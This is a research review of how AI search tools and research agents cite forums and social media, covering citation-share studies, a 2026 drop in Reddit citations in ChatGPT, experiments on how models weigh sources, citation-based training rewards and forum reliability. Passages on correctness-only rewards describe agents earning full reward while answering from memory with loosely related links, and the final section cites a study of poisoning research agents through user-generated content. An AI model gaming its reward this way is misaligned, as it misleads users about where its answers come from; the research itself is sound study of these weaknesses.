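| Ordinary Google results | 13.4% | 3.3% | 11.0% | 9.3 |
| Google AI Overviews | 8.5% | 3.7% | 10.3% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 0.1% | 6.9% | 27.3% | 3.2 |
| Perplexity's search with a Grok model | 0.0% | 8.7% | 13.1% | 5.7 |

Huang and colleagues counted YouTube as video and Wikipedia as an encyclopedia, so Perplexity's share for social media and forums rounds to zero even though it cited YouTube for 38.1% of the questions and Wikipedia for 58.0%. Adding the shares for social media and forums, video, and reference sites gives an upper limit for user-generated content in the broad sense, which is 34.3% for GPT-4o mini and 27.7% for ordinary search. The real figures are lower, because the reference category includes Britannica and the video category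 probably includes commercial streaming sites. Still, a model that almost never cites forums could use more user-generated content than ordinary search does.

A forum link may also contribute little to the answer that cites it. Huang and colleagues measured how well each cited page supported the statements in an AI Overview. Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for the pages cited with them. Part of that gap may come from the method, which looks for the best-matching passage on each page and so favors long pages over forum posts, which are often short.

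### What replaces the forums

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google's AI products do not replace the forums in ordinary search results with official sources. On December 7 and 8, 2025, they ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries, and the researchers compared which sites each one returned for the same query.

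AI Overviews and Gemini were both less likely than ordinary search to cite government sites, education sites and popular websites, and more likely to cite pages that Google owns. YouTube was among the sites that gained most in AI Overviews. A YouTube link could lead to a surgeon's lecture or a layperson's opinion, so counting domains can't show whether this made the sources worse.

Gemini never cited Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. All three sites block Google-Extended in their robots.txt files, the name websites use to opt out of Gemini's training and citations. The New York Times, Reuters and *Nature* block it too, and Gemini never cited them either. A low figure for social media can therefore come from a block that also removes some of the best sources, rather than from good judgment.

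Grossman and colleagues also asked Google's products what current members of Congress and losing candidates were known for. Gemini and AI Overviews both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search did. Gemini relied more on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from xAI. Neither is a social network or a forum, so a count of social media would probably miss both. The researchers found credibility ratings for about half of the sources. Among the rated sources, 15.0% of Gemini's had a medium or low rating, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 10.6% for ordinary search.

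A single post can matter more than these percentages suggest. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview showed Paul as the winner. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim, and a citation count would include that post as just one link among several.

### Chinese products

Results from American products may not carry over to other countries. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. The researchers asked 614 questions three times each and collected 160,860 citations. They work for a company that monitors AI search, and they designed the questions to study how brands show up in answers.

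They could classify 159,423 of these. News media received 28.8%, industry portals 24.1%, social media and independent creators 16.4%, and government sites 4.5%. The 16.4% is about twice the share that Huang and colleagues found for AI Overviews, but the Chinese category explicitly includes independent creators, and the questions covered shopping and brand reputation. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to the AI products.

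Ownership seems to affect which platforms agents cite. In Doubao's app, one domain received 28.6% of all citations, which Zhen and colleagues attribute to the influence of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Douyin. The pattern closely resembles the preference in Google's AI Overviews for YouTube, which Google owns.

In the Chinese data, the share of social media also depends on what is counted. The 26,089 citations to social media and creators went to only 68 of the more than 9,000 websites in the study, so social media would make up less than 1% of sources if each website were counted once. On DeepSeek and Yuanbao, which mark citations inside the text, 39.3% of the listed sources never appeared in the body of the answer, so counting the source list could give a different share for forums than counting the links in the text.

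### Reddit's fall in ChatGPT in August 2026

Reddit nearly disappeared from ChatGPT's citations in August 2026, at least in data from the companies that track them. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports Promptwatch's finding that Reddit's average share of ChatGPT Search citations fell 86.4%, from 3.83% between July 18 and August 7 to 0.52% between August 14 and 17.

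Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could have caused the drop and called the size of the drop provisional. Brandlight, a second marketing company, found nearly the same drop, which makes a fault less likely. Its *The August Citation Shift* (2026) compares August 9 with August 16, using 425,000 prompts across three markets and ten industries. Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell by 88.9% between those dates. Both companies sell services to brands that worry about this kind of change, and they may collect answers in similar ways, so their findings aren't fully independent.

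The cause was probably specific to Reddit and ChatGPT. Reddit's citations fell by only 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in Google's AI Mode over the same period, according to Promptwatch data reported by Axios. Brandlight found that citations of all other social networks combined barely changed. If ChatGPT had started citing social media less in general, those citations should have fallen too.

The most popular explanation is a change in how ChatGPT searches. ChatGPT runs background searches while it prepares an answer, and it can limit a search to one website with the "site:" operator. On August 8, the share of background searches that used this operator jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. The average number of searches per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83. This change could reduce citations of Reddit, since a search limited to a manufacturer's website can't return a Reddit thread.

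The timing fits only part of the drop. Reddit's share went from the high 3s to the mid 2s on August 8, but the larger fall came on August 14. By then the share of searches limited to one site had been steady for almost a week. Something else must have happened that day, but Promptwatch doesn't know what.

OpenAI might have told the model to avoid Reddit. Willison tried to check but couldn't, because OpenAI hides ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. As of August 20, the most thorough collection of leaked prompts he knew of contained no relevant change. His own experiments suggested that the search tool accepts a query, a limit on the age of pages and a list of websites.

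ChatGPT hadn't blocked Reddit altogether. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched one subreddit, a Reddit forum on a single subject, going back 3,650 days. Six of the answer's eight citations went to that subreddit. Mohanadasan concludes that the drop depends on the question. We can't tell from one answer how often this happens, but the example fits the search tool Willison describes.

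The low average could come from a few Reddit links scattered across many answers, or from heavy use of Reddit for a few questions. Suppose every ChatGPT answer has eight citations. If seven answers in every thousand cite Reddit six times and the rest never do, Reddit's share is about 0.5%, close to Promptwatch's figure. Most users would then never see a Reddit link, while a few would get answers built almost entirely on one forum.

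A similar drop occurred in September 2025, when Reddit fell from nearly 60% of sampled ChatGPT answers to roughly 10%, and Wikipedia from above 55% to under 20%, according to Semrush figures reported by Stan Ventures. Around September 10, Google had removed a setting that let software fetch up to 100 search results at once. Kevin Indig, an adviser to the software review site G2, thought this probably caused the drop. In his account, OpenAI bought search results from outside suppliers, and the change made it harder for them to reach the deeper results where Reddit threads often appear. If he is right, ChatGPT's citations changed sharply without any decision by OpenAI or Reddit. A change at a supplier could also explain the drop on August 14, 2026, but nobody has shown that there was one.

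Promptwatch's published averages end on August 17, so they don't show whether ChatGPT went back to citing Reddit as often as before. Later figures measure other things. *Product Pages Get 24% Of AI Citations, Reddit & YouTube 4%* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a study by the marketing firm Ten Speed of AI citations for business-to-business questions. Reddit may be less useful to someone buying accounting software than to someone choosing a pram, so this study can't settle the question either.

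Other sites have had similar swings, so a figure for any one website can go out of date within weeks. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported in November that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. Sources also change without any obvious event. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% in ordinary search.

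### What this means for research agents

None of the four academic and industry comparisons tested a research agent, and Promptwatch's August figures are for ChatGPT Search. There are reasons to expect research agents to cite forums and social platforms at a different rate, but some suggest a higher rate and others a lower one.

An agent runs more searches than a model that reads only the top few pages, and it can go further down the results. If Indig is right that Reddit threads often sit deep in Google's results, an agent will come across more of them. But an agent can also follow a forum post back to the study it mentions, and OpenAI's sample prompt includes an instruction to prefer original papers for scientific questions. Anthropic's testers complained about content farms, which are ordinary websites, so a count of forums and social media would not have detected the problem.

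How an agent divides up a question probably affects how often it cites forums more than any general preference does. A subagent looking for patients' experiences of dorvexin might search a migraine subreddit, as ChatGPT did in Mohanadasan's example. If ten of the finished report's 30 citations are Reddit threads about nausea and fights with insurers, its Reddit share is 33%, but every one of those links may be a reasonable choice. Another report with 30 citations might cite Reddit only once, a share of about 3%, but rely on that thread for the claim that dorvexin prevents three migraine days a month and so get the drug's main benefit wrong.

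## How language models weigh one source against another

An agent that has read both the dorvexin trial report and the forum thread still has to choose which number to put in its answer. Most recent models can pick out the more reliable of two sources when asked directly, but they vary widely in whether they use that judgment when they answer a question. Repetition and wording that echoes the question can sway a model toward a weaker source. Training probably contributes, because it often rewards a correct answer regardless of what the agent cites.

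### A test with invented people and invented sources

It is hard to test how a model weighs sources by using real ones, because the model may have learned a newspaper's reputation, or the disputed fact itself, in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoided both problems by inventing the sources and the facts. The study started with descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. It credited each description to a made-up government office, newspaper, private person or social media account. It then gave the pairs to thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with a two-option question about each disputed detail.

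One pair of tables describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The table credited to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives her date of birth as August 14, 1987, and the one credited to the user @AthleticRecess3286 gives it as October 15, 1986. The tables are otherwise identical. Sarah Kim doesn't exist, so no model can have memorized her date of birth.

The researchers asked each question with and without the source names. Each time they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, scaled so that the two add up to 100%. The preference score is the change in that probability:

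preference score = P(registry's date, sources named) − P(registry's date, no sources named)

Many models favor a table because of its position on the page, so the researchers also ran every pair in the opposite order and averaged the results. With invented probabilities, the Sarah Kim case might look like this:

| Position of the registry's table | Registry's date, no sources named | Registry's date, sources named | Change |
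|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Second | 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| Average | 50% | 62% | +12 points |

In the first row, the model gives the registry's date a probability of 70%, but it gave that date 60% before it had the registry as a source. The registry accounts for only 10 percentage points of the 70%.

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Among named sources, the overall ranking was government, then newspapers, then private people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media accounts. The models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So they don't seem to favor social media posts in general.

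But the ranking did not hold when text was repeated. Schuster and colleagues compared one government table with two identical social media tables. When both copies came from the same account, which adds no evidence, every model favored the social media answer, and the preference score moved by an average of 30.0 points. In the Sarah Kim example, a shift of that size would turn +12 into −18. Copies from two different accounts moved the score by 33.9 points. When the researchers printed the table once and listed both accounts above it, the score moved by only 6.2 points. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared, whereas a careful reader would count the sources behind it.

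This is worrying for research agents because web pages often copy one another. If five pages repeat the claim that dorvexin prevents three migraine days a month, a model may favor that number over the one in the trial report, which appears only once.

Schuster and colleagues told the 13 models to assess each source's credibility and to disregard simple repetition. This helped, but only the largest Llama model kept to its original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, worked better. They trained a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on pairs in which one table sometimes appeared twice. The copy learned to give the same probabilities as the original model did when each table appeared once.

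The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, and the test used only government offices and social media accounts. The training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced table from 45.9 points to 9.6. When the repeated table came from a social media account, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source over no source.

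This result is promising, but it comes from one small model reading tidy tables. The paper acknowledges that deleting the duplicate would also have worked in this setting. Copies on the web are often reworded, and we don't know whether the training would carry over to them.

### Famous names on identical text

When sources have real names, a model can draw on what it has learned about each institution's reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano. The models compared two texts under different source names and had to choose the news story with higher journalistic standards or the better research paper. The two texts had the same meaning, so any consistent choice must come from the name.

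The larger models in the group had strong, broadly similar preferences, which varied by subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers about health but only 19% for papers about computer vision. This seems a sensible use of the journal's name, since its editors are better placed to judge a drug trial than a method for recognizing faces. Similarly, models chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

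Models can also give too much weight to an outlet's name. Khan and colleagues had models choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events. The articles came from AllSides, a site that shows coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. A model that relies this heavily on names could overlook a good article from an outlet it ranks low, or accept a bad one from an outlet it ranks high.

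The form of a source's name also affects which source a model chooses. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. An institution may therefore lose most of its advantage when it publishes on a social platform, and an impostor with a convincing name might gain an advantage.

Telling the models not to favor any particular outlet did little to remove these preferences, and sometimes strengthened them. But prompting did work in a separate shopping test, where GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to focus on price. It seems easier to tell a model what to look for than to make it ignore something. This lends some support to Anthropic's source rules, which describe the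 warning signs of a bad page instead of just asking for objectivity.

### What makes a text persuasive

Many pages that an agent reads have no well-known name attached, so the agent has to judge them by their text. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this using real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, without web addresses or publication dates, and counted how often it sided with each. They also edited the paragraphs to see which changes made them more convincing to the model.

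Adding scientific references to a paragraph or rewriting it in a more objective tone made little difference or made it less convincing to language models. Paragraphs became more convincing when they opened with a sentence that stated the question and said the text was about it, although that sentence added no evidence. If the same holds for agents, a forum thread titled "Is dorvexin worth the money?" has an advantage over a trial report that doesn't contain the question in those words.

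The models in that study, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now very old. A newer test, *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), covers 13 models, including several large commercial ones. It uses 500 scenarios in which sources disagree, with a description of how often each source had been right before. Zhang, Jiang and Lu first asked the models which source had the better record, then asked in a separate conversation which claim to accept. They then swapped the two records and asked again. A model that follows the records should change its answer after the swap.

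The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show how many percentage points each model's choices shifted, regardless of direction, when the researchers changed one feature.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Records swapped | Evidence made independent | Order of text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
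| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

All seven models could identify the better record almost perfectly, so failure to recognize it can't explain why some of them didn't use it. Qwen3.5-27B was over 60 times as sensitive to the order of the text as to the sources' records. GPT-5.4 also responded little to the records, but it responded strongly to whether reports rested on separate observations. That is reasonable, and probably a useful defense against pages that copy one another. GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 in the same column doesn't necessarily mean that it can't spot shared evidence, because a model that always follows the better record has little room to respond to anything else.

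Prompts had a large effect in this study. Zhang, Jiang and Lu first organized the evidence into a structured record for two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then added a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle made the models' choices 39.2 and 47.2 points more sensitive to the sources' histories. A smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters didn't respond in the same way. Prompts can therefore change how some models use sources, despite the result of the AllSides test.

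### From small models to commercial agents

Because Schuster and colleagues used small open models, they could read exact probabilities, detect a shift of a few points that wouldn't change the final answer, and retrain a model to test a remedy. Companies rarely allow all of this with their best models. The results are good evidence that source names and repetition can each change an answer when everything else stays the same.

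They are much weaker evidence about how often ChatGPT or Claude uses a poor source. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol differ by more than 90 points in how they respond to the sources' records, so even a result for one commercial model may not hold for its successor.

A forced-choice test is also quite different from research. The model has to pick one of two answers, and in Schuster and colleagues' test it did so without reasoning step by step. A research agent can report that its sources disagree, or search for the registry's own website. Schuster and colleagues also tried adding the option "Can't be answered", which was the correct response when no sources were named. Most models rarely chose it, and some gave it a probability of less than 1%, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4%.

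Finally, these tests give the model its sources, while a commercial agent has to find them. The tests therefore can't show how search ranking and a model's preferences combine.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Short final answers are the easiest to score because they are either right or wrong.

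Rewarding only the correct answer leaves the choice of sources unscored. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four attempts all give the correct answer, 1945, and earn the full reward. One cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that all go back to the same source. A third ignores conflicting evidence that it found, and the last cites conflicting evidence as if it supported the answer. *SOAR* (2026) adds that the reward can't distinguish an answer based on retrieved pages from one the model already knew, so an agent could answer from memory, attach a loosely related link and still earn the full reward.

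Some evidence suggests that rewarding an agent only for correct answers makes its citations worse. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent this way. On a set of hard search questions, the average number of pages it cited fell from 3.8 to 3.5, and the number of intermediate facts its citations supported fell from 6.2 to 5.3, out of about 10. The agent had learned to find an answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the rest. These changes are modest and come from one model, but they are in the expected direction.

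We know little about how the big American companies reward their agents. Zhao and colleagues give a partial view of how Tencent, a Chinese technology company, does it, based on training logs from its Yuanbao search assistant. Of 256 answers that had already passed Tencent's check for correctness, 33.2% cited several pages that all traced back to one piece of evidence.

### Paying for better citations

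The obvious remedy is to make citations part of the reward. Zhang, Lv and colleagues split each training question into the facts an agent must establish along the way, and used an LLM judge to check whether the cited pages supported them. The reward for an attempt is

reward = (1 − α) × A + α × A × C

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. C measures how many of the facts the agent supported and connected to its answer, relative to the best attempt at the same question. The researchers set α to 0.3. A correct answer with a C of 0.5 therefore earns 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing however good its citations are. A correct answer with useless citations still earns 0.7.

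The resulting agent cited 4.3 pages on average and supported 6.6 facts, better than before either kind of training. It also gave more correct answers. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 24.8% when allowed long searches, compared with 18.9% for the agent rewarded only for answers. Better evidence and better answers seem to go together here, probably because an agent that must support each step is less likely to stop at a lucky guess.

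Setting α too high can hurt performance. In a smaller, 4-billion-parameter agent, raising it to 0.5 lowered scores on all four of the researchers' tests. Giving the citation reward to wrong answers as well was even worse, because training then reinforced some failed attempts.

Long reports are harder to reward because they have no single correct answer. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) point out in *DR Tulu* that the open research agents they compared, which were trained mainly on short questions, produced no citations. They trained their own agent on long reports, rewarding it for meeting criteria that an LLM updated during training and, separately, for its citations. The agent's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on a test of scientific reports that measures citation quality among other things.

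The citation reward doesn't appear to have caused the improvement. When Shao and colleagues split one training run in two and turned off the citation reward in one branch, both branches performed about equally well. They attribute the improvement to the criteria. Criteria can also catch some kinds of cheating, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that each sentence matches its source.

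The same agent changed where it searched depending on the task. It used an academic search engine 90% of the time on scientific questions, but general web search and browsing about 55% of the time on a broader set of tasks. Changing where to search is closer to choosing good sources than matching claims to pages is.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward that gives citation quality and correct formatting a weight of 0.2 each. Half of the reward depends on how well the report meets a list of content criteria. This reward encourages an agent to cite pages that support its claims, but the formula itself does not favor a trial report over a forum thread that says the same thing.

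Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to grade answers from 1 to 7, checking in order whether the sources support the main claim, whether they are independent, and how the answer handles conflicts between them. They then trained an agent using those grades as the only reward. According to a separate LLM judge, the agent's average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of its answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The agent worked from a fixed set of retrieved pages, so this training could not teach it to find better sources.

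Even this system considers a source's authority only when sources conflict. If two patients on a forum independently credit dorvexin with three fewer migraine days and the agent never finds the trial report, the agent's answer could get the top grade. None of these rewards directly measures whether a cited page is where the information came from.

### What human raters prefer

Developers could also train agents on human judgments, but people don't reliably reward good sources either. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed search-augmented models and voted for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 and estimated how an answer's features related to its chance of winning.

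Answers that cited social media, community platforms such as Substack, or technical sites such as Stack Overflow were slightly more likely to win. The coefficient for social media was 0.057, so an increase of one unit on the study's standardized scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.06. Answers that cited Wikipedia were less likely to win, with a coefficient of −0.071. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent news.

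These effects are small compared with those of answer length (0.334) and number of citations (0.209), and they are only correlations. For example, people who ask about a programming error may get links to Stack Overflow and like the answer because it fixed the error. So the votes don't show that people want more forum links in general.

More troubling, voters barely distinguished between citations that supported a claim and irrelevant ones. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an LLM checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. This fits with Li and Aral's finding that invented links raise trust as much as real ones. It is harder to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Perhaps people notice the number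 of links more easily when two answers appear side by side.

Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could use the votes to train reward models, possibly combined with objective checks of whether citations match their claims. Those checks would be essential, because an agent trained on the votes alone could earn almost as much reward for adding an irrelevant link as for finding one that supports its claim.

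## When a forum post is good evidence and when it misleads

A forum post is good evidence when its author saw or did the thing it describes. For example, someone who has taken dorvexin for six months knows whether the nausea wears off after a month, while a government office or newspaper probably doesn't. Most models rank social media below those sources, which makes sense for a date of birth or a drug's average effect but less sense for a question like this one.

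### What forums are good for

Forums are often the first place to record a software fault. When an update breaks a printer, people post their version numbers and error messages, and other users can repeat the steps to see if they get the same error. Forums can also show how well a product wears, because a reviewer might test a pram for a few days while its owners use it for two winters. And they contain local knowledge, such as which pharmacy in town has a drug in stock.

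A post can also be a first-hand statement by the person involved. If a developer explains on Reddit why she removed a feature, the agent should cite her post rather than a news story about it, provided the account is really hers.

Forum posts don't show how common something is. If forty people report the same printer fault, that is good evidence that the fault is real, but the owners of working printers have little reason to post.

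Forums can also lead to better sources. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a study in which 17 people saw Reddit posts about health alongside related scientific information. The posts led participants to research they would otherwise have missed, and the research helped them decide which posts to take seriously. One participant noticed that a popular diet tip had no scientific support. The study was small and relied on people's impressions, but a research agent could use threads in the same way, for example by reading about a side effect on a forum, searching for a trial that measured it, and citing the trial.

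### What forums lack

Readers usually know the author of a forum post only by a username. One exception is the medical subreddit r/AskDocs, which marks replies from verified clinicians and bans pseudoscience and AI-written text, according to *MedRedFlag* (2026). But *AskDoc* (2025) found that physicians wrote only 29.8% of the comments there between January 2020 and May 2022, and that nearly half of the posts got no comments. We therefore can't judge a citation to r/AskDocs without knowing who wrote the reply the agent used.

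Forums also have no editor who checks a post before it appears. How much this matters depends on the question, and studies of health advice have mixed results. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016), eight doctors and nine other people rated 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. Of the 78 complete ratings, 63 fell in the best two of four score bands. But the doctors sometimes disagreed sharply. On a thread about exposing a five-month-old to chickenpox, one doctor's ratings totalled 10 and another's totalled 23, on a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst).

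Kamiński, Borger and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems*, graded 3,550 replies on a Polish forum. They judged 35.4% medically sound, 19.5% harmless but unlikely to help, and 4.4% harmful. Most of the rest had nothing to do with the question. Nearly half of the sound replies told the person to see a doctor, which is good advice but of little use as a source for a report.

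At least one harmful reply appeared in 7.4% of all answered threads, but in 26.4% of those that mentioned an alarm symptom, such as blood in the stool. Part of this gap arises because Kamiński and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it overlooked an alarm symptom. That seems fair, since overlooking such a symptom can delay the diagnosis of a serious disease.

### Votes and corrections

Forums do have a substitute for editing, which is that readers vote and reply. This works less well than one might hope.

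In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists looked at 300 Reddit posts with photos of skin problems, and at the highest-voted comment on each that offered a diagnosis. In 31% of cases, the comment named a condition that none of the three had suggested. They rated the comments' accuracy 3.28 out of 5 on average. But all three dermatologists agreed on only 52.3% of the posts, so some of the mismatch is due to the photos.

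Technical advice has a clearer standard, because experts can check whether code is secure. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) checked 1,429 answers about Java security on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and judged 644 of them insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Of 536 answers that askers had accepted, 45% were insecure.

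These shares don't apply to Stack Overflow as a whole, since Fischer and colleagues studied only code that appeared there more than once, and their data end in 2017. Voters were probably rewarding code that made an error message go away, and code that skips a security check often does that. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) describes a similar problem in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts, where people rating the helpfulness of health notes often rewarded fluent writing over accuracy.

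A correction can also appear in a comment while the answer itself stays unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, studied answers that a commenter had called outdated. In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within a day of the answer, so the advice was probably out of date when it was posted. Only 20.5% of the outdated answers were ever updated. A person who scrolls down will see the warning, but an agent that extracts only the answer or a snippet of it may miss it.

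### Glue on pizza

The best-known case of an AI system misreading a forum is from May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. An overview told people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke in a Reddit comment.

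Google's head of search, Liz Reid, said some overviews had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", according to Tom's Guide's *Google doubles down on AI Overviews after telling users to eat rocks*. Reid also defended forums as a source of authentic information. Google said in its own account, *AI Overviews*, that many of the screenshots circulating at the time were fake. The glue answer was real, and Roytburg (2024) still described it as persistent in mid-June, in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*.

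This was a search summary from an early product, so it is weak evidence about research agents in late 2026. But it shows why the citation checks described earlier aren't enough. The link worked and led to a real comment that recommended glue, but anyone reading the thread would have known it was a joke.

### Which comments reach the answer

Reddit's AI search, Reddit Answers, combines posts and comments from across the site into one answer with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 advice and support communities, repeating each question three times in total. They then collected the full threads behind the answers, 14.68 million comments in all, to compare the comments Reddit Answers used with those it didn't use.

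Reddit Answers mostly chose comments that were already popular. The median chosen comment had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment that wasn't chosen. Chosen comments also came earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Only 0.53% of them had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. This preference for popular comments is reassuring only if votes are a good guide to accuracy, and on Stack Overflow it would have favored the insecure code.

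Within a thread, formal writing improved a comment's chances and personal experience reduced them. Both effects shrank but remained when Goyal and colleagues controlled for votes and position. Comments by the person who had asked the question also had lower odds, which is unfortunate because that person is often the only one who can report whether the advice worked.

The rewriting then removed most of the remaining personal voice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers built from them. A comment like "my migraines eased after a month on dorvexin", which is good evidence about one patient, might become "dorvexin can take a month to work", a medical claim with a forum thread as its source.

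Reddit Answers may also miss local knowledge. When a question came from one of the smaller communities, about two-thirds of the posts it retrieved came from larger ones. The smaller communities included forums on Australian law and New Zealand personal finance, where advice from a bigger foreign forum could be wrong. Goyal and colleagues didn't measure how often that happened.

Reddit Answers searches only Reddit, and a research agent may choose sources differently. The audit also can't fully separate popularity from relevance, since a popular comment may be the one that best answers the question. The results held when the researchers compared only direct replies to the original post, so relevance is less likely to be the whole explanation.

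### When the same page keeps coming back

The most useful evidence on research agents themselves comes from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study. It tested three open research systems and two commercial ones with 176 questions on 11 topics. It counted eight platforms as user-generated content: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

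| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% of 2,200 | 16.9% of 1,945 |
| STORM | 18.7% of 5,007 | 18.6% of 4,956 |
| OmniThink | 23.4% of 1,043 | 18.9% of 428 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible to outsiders | 12.1% of 5,157 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible to outsiders | 0.4% of 748 |

OpenAI's agent cited these platforms three times. It gave far fewer citations per report than Google's agent, but that doesn't explain the gap, because it would have cited them about 90 times if they had made up the same share of its citations as of Google's. The difference could come from which sources the agent retrieved, which of those it used, or which it cited. The test used o4-mini-deep-research, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's other research models.

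These shares are probably higher than they would be for typical questions, because Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov chose topics where people value advice from other users, such as canceling a cable contract or finding brunch in Detroit. Many of the 176 questions are also rewordings of one another. On the other hand, the list of eight platforms omits some user-written sites that the open systems cited, including Yelp and the cable company's own customer forum.

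The rewordings let the researchers measure how often the same page turned up. They call this recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page:

recurrence = related questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all related questions asked

Suppose someone asks an agent eight questions about dorvexin, such as whether it works and how it compares with older drugs. If the agent retrieves the forum thread for six of them and the trial report for two, the thread has a recurrence of 75% and the trial report has 25%. A mistake in the thread could then affect six answers. In the real data, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner, a recurrence of 100%.

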